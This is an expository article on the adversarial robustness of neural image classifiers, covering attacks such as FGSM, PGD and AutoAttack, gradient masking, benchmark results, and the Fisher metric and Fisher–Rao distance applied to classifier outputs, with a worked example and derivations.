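# Information geometry and the adversarial robustness of neural classifiers

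## Small perturbations, norm balls and the usual tests of robustness

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Research on it grew quickly from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image-recognition networks fail with changes people could not see. Information geometry, a branch of mathematics, treats a family of probability distributions as a curved space with its own lengths and shortest paths. It applies to robustness because a neural classifier turns every input into a probability distribution over labels, so a small change to an image also moves the output from one distribution to another.

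The standard tests of robustness do not measure that movement. They measure the change in pixels, limit its size, and check whether the label stays the same. Information-geometric work builds on this pixel-based analysis and criticises it, so this section explains the analysis first.

### From an image to a label, and a panda that became a gibbon

To a classifier, a colour image x is a long list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. From these the network computes one score per class, z₁(x), …, z_M(x). These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

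pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x)).

The probabilities are positive and sum to one, and the predicted class f(x) is the class with the highest probability. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes no label but pushes the top probability much closer to one. This effect causes a good deal of trouble in testing, as explained below.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint, noise-like pattern to a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. To make the pattern, they computed the derivative of the network's training loss with respect to each input number, kept only its sign, and multiplied by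 0.007. This is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), an ordinary 8-bit PNG file could not store the perturbation. A later section discusses why such a small change is enough.

### Norm balls, worst-case loss and the margin

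To study such failures systematically, one has to settle what the attacker may do. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), made this the first step of their method, and the field now calls the answer a threat model. The usual one is a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of the original:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }.

Most tests measure distance with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, so within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, every number in the image can change by up to ε at once.

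Pixel values are usually stored as integers from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to the interval from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of ε = 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets each red, green and blue value change by at most 8 of the 255 steps. This is the standard radius for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The standard radius for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, is 4/255.

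The usual ℓ2 setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 0.5, and this ball has a very different shape from the ℓ∞ ball. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 ball. A perturbation of length 0.5 that changes only one number moves it by half its range, which puts the result outside the ℓ∞ ball.

Inside the ball one looks for the worst case. Write ℓ(x′, y; θ) for the loss of a network with parameters θ on input x′ when the true class is y. With the common cross-entropy loss this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. The worst-case loss at x is the maximum over the ball, and adversarial training chooses θ to make its average small:

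min_θ E [ max_{x′ ∈ B(x, ε)} ℓ(x′, y; θ) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* that the inner problem is generally intractable, so in practice each training step runs an approximate attack on the current batch of images and then updates θ using the attacked images.

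The margin of an input x is the distance from x to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. A correctly classified image is safe against every change in the ball exactly when its margin is larger than ε. The distribution of margins would give the exact worst-case accuracy at every ε, but computing all the margins is infeasible for a large network. Researchers instead report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under a particular attack within a stated norm ball. Because robust accuracy depends on the attack, a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

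### How PGD and AutoAttack search the ball

The workhorse is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss. In an ℓ∞ ball one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(xₜ, y; θ)) ].

The attacker starts from the original image or a random point in the ball, runs the network forward, and backpropagates to find how the loss changes with each pixel value. The attacker then moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it. The attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats the process. In an ℓ2 ball, the step instead follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer.

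FGSM is PGD with a single step of size ε, and *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) accordingly describes PGD as the multi-step variant of FGSM. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses typical defaults of 100 steps of size 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255. Four steps can move a pixel value from the centre of the ball to its limit, and the attack uses the rest to search the surface of the ball for a point with higher loss.

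PGD can fail because the step size is badly chosen or because the gradient vanishes. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the true class. If the network's logits are so large that the true class has a probability indistinguishable from one, this gradient is almost zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. If it does, PGD leaves the input unchanged, even though a small perturbation might change the predicted class.

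Croce and Hein built AutoAttack against both problems, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if all of them fail:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and climbs the cross-entropy.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same when all the logits grow by a common factor.
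- FAB looks for the closest point on the other side of the decision boundary.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that help.

When Croce and Hein reran published evaluations, APGD-DLR by itself got below the reported robust accuracy in 45 of 49 cases, FAB in 39, APGD-CE in 21 and Square Attack in 17. On its worst model, APGD-CE left robust accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best attack did, while the largest gap for APGD-DLR was less than 12 points. A defence tested only with cross-entropy PGD can therefore appear very robust when a stronger attack would defeat it. A network can also overfit to the one attack used in its training, which is why *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) recommends tests that combine several attacks.

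For networks without such defects, the two tests give fairly similar results. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares them on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. For eleven of its robust classifiers, accuracy is 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. Differences of this size can change a ranking. A WideResNet-50-2 led an XCiT-S12 by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack, although the second gap is only seven images and may well be noise.

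### Attacks bound from above, certificates from below

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example in *RobustBench*, the main public leaderboard for this kind of robustness. On 50 CIFAR-10 images, one network's robust accuracy was 58% under simple PGD and 52% under two of AutoAttack's four components.

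A certificate errs in the opposite direction. It is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the predicted class. An image without such a proof may be perfectly safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ exact worst-case accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack.

The gap between the two ends can be wide. Picot and colleagues wrote in 2021 that certified defences did not yet match the best performance, and that those that rely on convex relaxations could not scale to high-dimensional data. Randomized smoothing, which works by adding noise, scales better.

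### Gradient masking and its symptoms

The upper bound is most misleading under gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail because the gradients are uninformative, although adversarial examples still exist. The large-logit network above is one instance. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a more alarming one, because AutoAttack misses it. The researchers put a small convolutional network in front of an ordinary classifier and combined several such models into a randomized ensemble. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble scored 90.8% (± 2.5 points) under AutoAttack, because the front end made the gradients uninformative and the randomness defeated Square Attack. Under adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, its accuracy was virtually zero.

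Published defences have also failed. An early copy of RobustBench's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, with entries up to 2020, lists a Jacobian-regularized network at 0.26% robust accuracy and a manifold-regularized one at 1.35%. Manifold regularization aims to smooth the classifier's response to its input. Several of the information-geometric defences have the same aim, which is a good reason to read their robustness figures with some suspicion.

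The plainest symptom of masking is robust accuracy that hardly falls as ε grows. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so increasing ε can only help the attacker. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports the expected decline. Small CIFAR-10 networks trained on ten-step PGD scored 46.95% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The experimenters may have trained a separate network for each ε, in which case the accuracy of a single fixed network should drop even faster. If accuracy had stayed near 47% up to 32/255, the sensible conclusion would be that the attack was broken.

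A result is also suspicious when an attack with less information does better than one with more. Square Attack sees only the network's outputs, and it is normally the weakest of the four. *Mind the box* (2021) reports both the normal order and the reverse, in tests with the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). The paper's own network kept 71.8% accuracy under Square Attack and 60.8% under the two gradient-climbing attacks. A defence by Xiao and colleagues showed the reverse, with 20.2% under Square Attack and 32.2% and 33.4% under the gradient-climbing attacks. Under FAB it kept 78.6%, almost the clean accuracy of 79.4%. *Auto-ART* automates a check of this kind before it runs its full tests.

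A robustness test is also suspect if one FGSM step does more damage than a hundred PGD steps, if random sampling in the ball finds adversarial examples where PGD found none, or if gradients are exactly zero across many inputs.

RobustBench deals with the problem partly by restricting which classifiers it accepts. Croce and colleagues require that a classifier generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness when it classifies, and run no optimisation loop inside the network. They also invite adaptive attacks from outsiders. Some researchers design adaptive attacks against their own defences. In *MeanSparse* (2024), Amini and colleagues adapted PGD to their method of filtering out small variations in a network's features. The adapted attack lowered the network's accuracy more than plain 50-step PGD did, but they report that a significant gain remained.

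### Where the numbers stand in 2026

RobustBench's tables have these leaders:

| Dataset and ball | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Robust accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 0.00% |

The first row belongs to a very large WideResNet by Bartoldson and colleagues from 2024, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks first. Progress has slowed. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ test, the network of Madry and colleagues scored 44.04% and the best entry of October 2020 scored 65.87%, but the next four years added fewer than eight points. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Some figures also differ between sources. Bunzel lists the MeanSparse networks at 75.28%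 on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, while RobustBench's own tables list them at 73.10% and 58.92%. RobustBench prefers the lowest credible figure from any attack, which might explain the difference, but I would not rely on either source's figures for a close comparison.

Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images. Bunzel measured this loss by comparing 186 robust models with undefended ones. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ setting, the gap was 7.6 points, though he had to compare more than half of those models with an undefended network of a related architecture instead.

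Theory suggests that the tradeoff need not be this severe. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study two-class problems in which the classifier may take any shape. Under mild conditions on the data, they prove that the decision boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times √ε of the ideal boundary, and within a constant times ε if the ideal boundary is smooth. Their finite-data version, however, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the input dimension. No dataset comes close to the size needed for 3,072 dimensions, so the theorem does little to explain the gaps Bunzel measured.

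### What a norm-ball result leaves unsaid

Suppose that the 73.71% is exactly right. It still holds only for one way of measuring distance. A network by Carmon and colleagues has 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench's ℓ∞ test. In *Mind the box*, what appears to be the same network keeps 8.3% under an ℓ1 attack of radius 12. Nor does closeness in pixels track what people would regard as a small change. Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and an ordinary network still got 74.4% of them right, while three adversarially trained networks managed between 22.0% and 38.8%. (Averaged over many kinds of corruption, adversarial training does help.)

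Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how many directions change a model's prediction. An image counts as a failure if one perturbation succeeds, whether the label flips along a single narrow direction or along hundreds. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) proposes measuring how rare the successful perturbations are. In its experiments, every undefended or weakly defended model scored 0% under attack, so robust accuracy could not be used to compare them.

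Counting label changes ignores how far the probabilities move. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the worst perturbation in the ball lowers the probability of the true class from 0.95 to 0.51 on one image. The label holds, so the image counts as a success. On another image the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, which counts as a failure even though the output distribution has hardly changed. Picot and colleagues point out that the probabilities determine where the decision boundary lies, so one can study robustness by measuring how sharply the probabilities change with x. This requires a way to measure the distance between two output distributions.

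## The Fisher metric and the Fisher–Rao distance of a classifier's outputs

The usual way to compare two output distributions in machine learning is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions p and q over the same K classes (K is the M of the softmax formula above), it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ).

This is the average log ratio of a label's probability under p to its probability under q, with labels drawn from p. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q usually changes the value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

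For one of the two images at the end of the last section, the true class's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.51, which is a KL divergence of 0.477 (0.801 with the arguments swapped). For the other, it falls from 0.51 to 0.49, a divergence of 0.0008. By this measure, the first image moves about 600 times as far as the second, yet the first counts as a success under robust accuracy and the second as a failure.

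### The KL divergence of a small step

Let p(x) be the output distribution at input x, and let δ be a small perturbation. KL(p(x) ‖ p(x+δ)) is zero at δ = 0 and cannot be negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum and the slope there is zero in every direction. The divergence therefore has no first-order term. To find the second-order term, expand the log-probability of each class around x:

ln pₖ(x+δ) ≈ ln pₖ + δᵀ∇ln pₖ + ½ δᵀ(∇²ln pₖ)δ.

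Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input, ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives, and everything on the right is evaluated at x. Putting this into the definition of KL cancels the ln pₖ terms and leaves

KL ≈ − δᵀ(Σₖ pₖ∇ln pₖ) − ½ δᵀ(Σₖ pₖ∇²ln pₖ)δ.

Since pₖ∇ln pₖ = ∇pₖ, the sum in the linear term is the gradient of Σₖ pₖ. The probabilities always add up to one, so this gradient is zero, as expected. For the quadratic term, the rules of differentiation give

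pₖ∇²ln pₖ = ∇²pₖ − pₖ(∇ln pₖ)(∇ln pₖ)ᵀ.

The ∇²pₖ terms also sum to zero, and the two minus signs cancel. The result is

KL(p(x) ‖ p(x+δ)) = ½ δᵀG(x)δ + O(‖δ‖³), where G(x) = Σₖ pₖ(∇ln pₖ)(∇ln pₖ)ᵀ.

The input Fisher matrix G(x) has one row and one column per input component and no negative eigenvalues. Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence gives the same quadratic term, so the asymmetry becomes negligible for small steps.

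Among perturbations δ of Euclidean length ε, the quadratic estimate is largest when δ points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. The estimate is then ½ε²λ_max. This eigenvalue is the Fisher norm. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) uses the corresponding eigenvector as the direction of a one-step attack.

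The second-order formula for KL divergence is accurate only when the third-order term it neglects is small. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared predicted with measured divergences in 99 cases across 11 language models. The median ratio of measured to predicted KL was 1.000, with a range of 0.948 to 1.224. The experiments used small perturbations of the networks' internal activations, not their inputs, so the results are good evidence for the formula but not for its use across a whole norm ball.

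The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the estimate's error on four CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of up to 8/255 per value. They found errors between 0.000027 and 0.0017 and concluded that these are negligible. However, they compared the error with the Fisher norm rather than the KL divergence, so we can't tell from their figures what share of the divergence the estimate misses. Their theoretical limit on the error grows with the cube of the number of inputs, which makes it too large to be useful for images.

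### The same matrix, written with logits

A second formula for G separates the network's steepness from its confidence. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix whose row k is the gradient of the logit zₖ with respect to the input. Softmax gives ln pₖ = zₖ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and differentiating this yields

∇ln pₖ = ∇zₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ = Jᵀ(eₖ − p),

where eₖ is the vector with a one in position k and zeros elsewhere. Substituting into the definition of G gives

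G = Jᵀ[Σₖ pₖ(eₖ − p)(eₖ − p)ᵀ]J = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

The matrix in the middle, C = diag(p) − ppᵀ, has pₖ(1 − pₖ) on its diagonal and −pⱼpₖ elsewhere. J describes how fast the logits change with the input, and C describes how fast the probabilities change with the logits. When one class has a probability close to one, every entry of C is close to zero, so G can be tiny even where the logits change quickly.

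Zhang and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the Fisher norm:

λ_max(G) ≤ 2 maxₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) · ‖J‖²,

where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J stretches any vector. The version in their main text leaves out the factor of 2 and is wrong, as the worked example below shows. The version in their appendix is correct.

They also describe G as the variance of the logit gradients ∇zₖ when the class k is drawn from p. This identity is exact, but in their numerical check the relative error fell only from 186% with 32 samples to 116% with 1,024, whereas sampling error should have shrunk more than fivefold. The check is probably at fault, because it drew random inputs, while the variance in the identity is over classes at one fixed input.

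### A ruler borrowed from the outputs

Geometers call G the pullback of the Fisher metric, which measures lengths in the set of probability distributions. Under the Fisher metric, a small change dp has squared length Σₖ dpₖ²/pₖ. Dividing by pₖ makes a given change count for more when the probability is small. In a two-class problem, moving a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 covers a length of 0.083, compared with 0.020 for moving it from 0.50 to 0.51.

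The space of images has no comparable distance of its own, but one can measure a step between two images by the distance between the network's output distributions for them. For a very small step δ from x, G(x) gives this length as √(δᵀG(x)δ).

Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the rank of G is at most K − 1, where K is the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, at most nine of the 3,072 independent input directions change the output to first order. G assigns zero length to the other directions, of which there are at least 3,063.

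A step along one of those 3,063 directions can still change the network's output. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022) explain in *Canonical foliations of neural networks* that, under some assumptions, these directions fit together into surfaces on which the output is constant. The surfaces can curve, so a straight step that starts out along one may leave it.

The Fisher matrix used in training neural networks has the same formula as the one used in work on robustness, but its derivatives are with respect to the weights. It describes how the outputs respond when training changes the network, and it is the basis of natural-gradient methods. In work on robustness, the weights are fixed and the input is the parameter. Tron and colleagues mention that some researchers call the input version the "local data matrix" to avoid confusion. The two matrices also differ in size, since the weight version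 has a row for every weight and the input version has a row for every pixel value. A result about the weight version, such as its link to suitable learning rates, does not carry over to adversarial examples.

### Chentsov's theorem, and why it does not measure harm

Why use Σ dpₖ²/pₖ and not, say, the plain Euclidean Σ dpₖ²? The standard answer is a theorem by the mathematician Nikolai Chentsov, and a coin makes the idea clear. Suppose that whenever a classifier's label comes out as "cat", someone flips a fair coin and writes "cat, heads" or "cat, tails". The coin has nothing to do with the image, so this relabelling should not alter how far apart two output distributions are. A cat probability p has become two probabilities of p/2, and a change dp has become two changes of dp/2. The Fisher metric gives

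2 · (dp/2)² / (p/2) = dp²/p,

exactly as before. The Euclidean formula gives 2 · (dp/2)² = dp²/2, half of what it was.

Splitting outcomes in fixed proportions in this way is a Markov embedding. Discarding the coin afterwards is a sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that keeps all the information about the parameter (here, the image). *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) notes that if sufficient statistics leave a structure unchanged, so do Markov embeddings, which are easier to picture.

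Chentsov proved that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only metric defined on all models with finitely many outcomes that is invariant under all sufficient statistics (*Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, 2017). He worked only with strictly positive probabilities, because the metric's formula divides by them (*The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric*, 2013). Softmax probabilities are always positive, so the theorem covers them.

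The Fisher metric's uniqueness depends on which invariance is required. *Invariant metric under deformed Markov embeddings with overlapped supports* (2019) replaces the usual Markov embeddings with modified ones, and for one kind the invariant metric is unique only under further conditions.

Zhao and colleagues value the Fisher matrix because it does not depend on how a network is built, as long as its outputs stay the same. This property does not require Chentsov's theorem, since any measure that uses only the outputs has it, including the Euclidean distance between probability vectors. The theorem uses a stronger condition, which concerns splitting and merging outcomes.

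The theorem also does not determine how to measure distance between inputs. The Fisher norm compares the change in the output with the Euclidean length of the change in pixels, and that way of measuring the input is a human choice. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the Fisher norm by 65,025, although the classifier is the same.

The invariance that the theorem requires prevents the Fisher metric from weighting errors by the harm they cause. Swapping the names of two classes loses no information, so an invariant metric has to treat all classes alike. If the probabilities change by the same amounts, mistaking one breed of terrier for another counts as much as mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

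The metric also does not depend on which label is correct or where the decision boundary lies. Suppose a three-class output moves from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and the first class is the true one. The predicted label and the cross-entropy loss stay the same, but the KL divergence is 0.22. That is about 275 times the divergence when a two-class output moves from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), which changes the predicted label.

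Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, call a perturbation a "pseudo-attack" if it raises the loss without changing the predicted label. They propose to avoid pseudo-attacks by moving the whole output distribution as far as possible. But a perturbation that lowers the correct class's probability from 0.95 to 0.51 moves the distribution a long way and is still a pseudo-attack, because the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.67 and the predicted label stays the same. Moving the distribution further may well make a change of label more likely, but it does not guarantee one.

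### From the simplex to a sphere

The KL divergence is a convenient measure of small steps, but unlike the Fisher–Rao distance, it is not a distance. The Fisher–Rao distance between two distributions is the length of the shortest path between them, as measured by the Fisher metric. Finding a shortest path in a curved space usually means solving differential equations, but for distributions over a finite set of classes, a change of variables makes this unnecessary.

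The distributions over K classes form a simplex (a triangle when K is 3). Replace each probability by uₖ = 2√pₖ. A small change in pₖ then changes uₖ by duₖ = dpₖ/√pₖ, so

Σₖ duₖ² = Σₖ dpₖ²/pₖ.

In the new coordinates, Fisher length is ordinary length. The probabilities sum to one, so Σₖ uₖ² = 4, which means that the point u lies on a sphere of radius 2, in the part where no coordinate is negative. The shortest path on a sphere is an arc of a great circle, and its length is the radius times the angle between the two endpoints. For distributions p and q, the cosine of that angle is the inner product of the two vectors divided by 4, which is Σₖ √(pₖqₖ). Hence

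d_FR(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σₖ √(pₖqₖ)).

Picot and colleagues derive this formula for classifiers and use the squared distance as a training penalty, which they call FIRE. Their general definition of the distance, which minimises over paths through input space, requires G to be invertible, and the rank limit shows that for image classifiers it is not. Working on the sphere avoids this problem because the metric on the simplex is invertible.

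The two definitions can give different distances, because the great-circle arc may pass through distributions that the network does not produce for any input. The closed-form distance is then shorter than every path through input space. Zhao and colleagues show more generally that the distance between two outputs is never larger than the distance between the corresponding inputs under the pullback metric.

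With two classes, only the difference h between the logits matters, and the probability of the first class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). The square roots of p and 1 − p are the sine and cosine of an angle whose tangent is √(p/(1 − p)) = e^(h/2). The distance is twice the change in this angle:

d_FR = 2 |arctan(e^(h′/2)) − arctan(e^(h/2))|.

Picot and colleagues prove that this distance is at most half of |h′ − h|. It is 0.48 when h goes from 0 to 1, but only 0.005 when h goes from 10 to 11.

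### How the measures limit one another

The Hellinger distance, an older measure that appears often in this literature, is H = √(1 − Σₖ √(pₖqₖ)). On the sphere, it corresponds to the straight chord between two points, while the Fisher–Rao distance is the arc. The two are related by H = √2 · sin(d_FR/4). H increases with d_FR, so both distances put pairs of distributions in the same order, from closest to furthest apart.

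Total variation, TV = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|, is the easiest of the measures to interpret because it is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of labels.

For the two images above, the four measures give these values:

| Measure | Range | 0.95 to 0.51 (label holds) | 0.51 to 0.49 (label flips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 to infinity | 0.477 | 0.0008 |
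| Fisher–Rao distance | 0 to π | 1.100 | 0.040 |
| Hellinger distance | 0 to 1 | 0.384 | 0.014 |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.440 | 0.020 |

All four put the image whose label holds well ahead, so the mismatch with robust accuracy does not come from a peculiarity of KL.

Several inequalities link the measures. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), is the most useful one for classifiers, because it turns a small KL divergence into a limit on how much any class probability can change. Zhang and colleagues use it for this purpose. The Fisher–Rao distance limits total variation on both sides:

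1 − cos(d_FR/2) ≤ TV ≤ sin(d_FR/2).

It also sets a minimum for KL. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of ln √(qₖ/pₖ) over labels drawn from p is at most the logarithm of the average, which is ln Σₖ √(pₖqₖ). Multiplying by −2 gives

KL(p ‖ q) ≥ −2 ln cos(d_FR/2) ≥ 2(1 − cos(d_FR/2)).

Picot and colleagues prove the weaker bound on the right. For small steps, KL is close to ½ d_FR², which matches the expansion in terms of G.

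There is no reverse inequality that bounds KL divergence from above in terms of the Fisher–Rao distance. Let p be (0.5, 0.5) and let q give the second class a probability of one in a million. The KL divergence is 6.2 and the Fisher–Rao distance is 1.569. If the probability falls to one in a trillion, KL more than doubles to 13.1, while the distance rises only to 1.571. KL has no maximum, whereas the Fisher–Rao distance cannot exceed π, which it reaches when no class has positive probability under both distributions. A few extreme images can therefore account for most of a sum of KL divergences over many images, but they cannot dominate a sum of Fisher–Rao distances to the same degree.

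### A worked example

Consider a logistic classifier with two inputs and weights w = (3, 4). The logit difference is h = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Take an input on the decision boundary, where h = 0 and both classes have probability ½. For two classes the formula for G reduces to p(1 − p)wwᵀ, which here is

G = ¼ × [9 12; 12 16] = [2.25 3; 3 4],

with a semicolon between the rows. Its eigenvalues are 6.25 and 0, so the Fisher norm is 6.25. The sensitive direction is (0.6, 0.8), parallel to w. Moving along (−0.8, 0.6) leaves h, and therefore the output, unchanged.

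If the attacker moves a distance ε = 0.1 in the sensitive direction, then δ = (0.06, 0.08) and the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence is ½ × 0.1² × 6.25 = 0.03125. This step raises h to 0.5 and the probability of the favoured class to 0.622, so the exact KL divergence is 0.0309, about 1% below the estimate. The Fisher–Rao distance is 0.247, compared with an estimate of 0.1 × √6.25 = 0.25 from the metric at the starting point. The probability changes by 0.122, within the bound of 0.124 given by Pinsker's inequality.

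The approximation gets worse as the step grows:

| ε | Estimated KL | Exact KL | Estimated distance | Exact Fisher–Rao distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.247 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.636 | 1.25 | 1.013 |
| 1.0 | 3.125 | 1.814 | 2.50 | 1.407 |

At ε = 1 the estimate of KL is 72% too high, because G measures the output's sensitivity only at the starting point. The output becomes less sensitive as it approaches certainty, and by ε = 1 it is already close.

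The example also shows why the upper bound on the Fisher norm needs its factor of 2. If the two classes have logits h/2 and −h/2, the probabilities are unchanged, ‖J‖² is 12.5, and the largest pₖ(1 − pₖ) is ¼. The bound is then 6.25, which equals the true Fisher norm. Dropping the factor of 2 would give 3.125, which is too small.

The analysis so far uses Euclidean balls, but the most common tests use ℓ∞ balls. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, the attacker can choose δ = (0.1, 0.1), which raises h by 0.7 and gives a Fisher–Rao distance of 0.343. With two classes, the most damaging ℓ∞ step always follows the signs of the weights. With more classes the problem is harder, because the leading eigenvector maximises δᵀGδ only when the Euclidean length of δ is fixed. Wei and colleagues take the sign of each component of that eigenvector and multiply by ε, which is a reasonable shortcut but need not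 find the maximum over the ℓ∞ ball.

### Finding the leading eigenvector without building G

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so its input Fisher matrix has about 22.7 billion entries. Storing them in single precision would take about 90 gigabytes per image. However, the matrix has a low rank, and one can find its leading eigenvector without storing the full matrix.

One way to find the leading eigenvector of G is to use a K × K matrix. Let n be the number of input values, and let A be the n × K matrix whose column k is √pₖ ∇ln pₖ, so that G = AAᵀ. The K × K matrix AᵀA has the same non-zero eigenvalues as G, because if AᵀAv = λv, multiplying both sides by A gives G(Av) = λ(Av). If v is the leading eigenvector of AᵀA, then Av, rescaled to length one, is the leading eigenvector of G. In the worked example, AᵀA is 25/8 × [1 −1; −1 1]. Its leading eigenvalue is again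 6.25, with an eigenvector proportional to (1, −1), and multiplying this eigenvector by A gives a vector parallel to w.

According to Zhang and colleagues, this method requires on the order of nK² + K³ operations and nK stored numbers. Decomposing G directly requires on the order of Kn² + n³ operations and n² stored numbers. For CIFAR-10, n³ is about 29 billion and nK² is about 307,000. These counts exclude computing the gradients, which takes a backward pass through the network for each class.

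Power iteration is the other common method. It starts from some vector η of length one and repeats the update

η ← Gη / ‖Gη‖, where Gη = Σₖ pₖ(gₖᵀη)gₖ and gₖ = ∇ln pₖ.

Computing the inner products gₖᵀη first avoids forming G. Each multiplication by G enlarges the part of η along the leading eigenvector more than any other part, so η turns towards that eigenvector. Convergence is slow if the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal. With stored gradients, T steps take on the order of TnK operations. One can also use G = JᵀCJ, computing Jη with a forward-mode derivative and multiplying by Jᵀ with one backward pass, so that the number of passes per step no longer depends on the number of classes.

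Zhao and colleagues timed their attack with several methods, including the Lanczos algorithm, which is related to power iteration and can find several eigenvectors at once. To save time when there are many classes, they also tried replacing the full sum with a sample of classes drawn from p. The sample size was about one fifth of the number of classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, seconds | ImageNet, seconds |
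|---|---|---|
| Full decomposition of G | 1.49 | intractable |
| Lanczos | 0.30 | 58.63 |
| Power iteration | 0.28 | 47.79 |
| Lanczos, sampled classes | 0.15 | 7.23 |
| Power iteration, sampled classes | 0.25 | 3.15 |

They found that sampling did not weaken the attack. But sampling can badly distort the Fisher norm. Suppose a two-class network assigns a probability of 99.9% to its predicted label. The unlikely class then contributes 99.9% of the Fisher norm, because its log-probability has by far the larger gradient. With 200 draws there is an 82% chance of never drawing that class, and the estimate is then about a thousand times too small. The estimated direction is still correct in this two-class case, which may help explain why sampling did not weaken the attack. The full sum or the K × K matrix is therefore the better choice when the eigenvalue is used to measure sensitivity.

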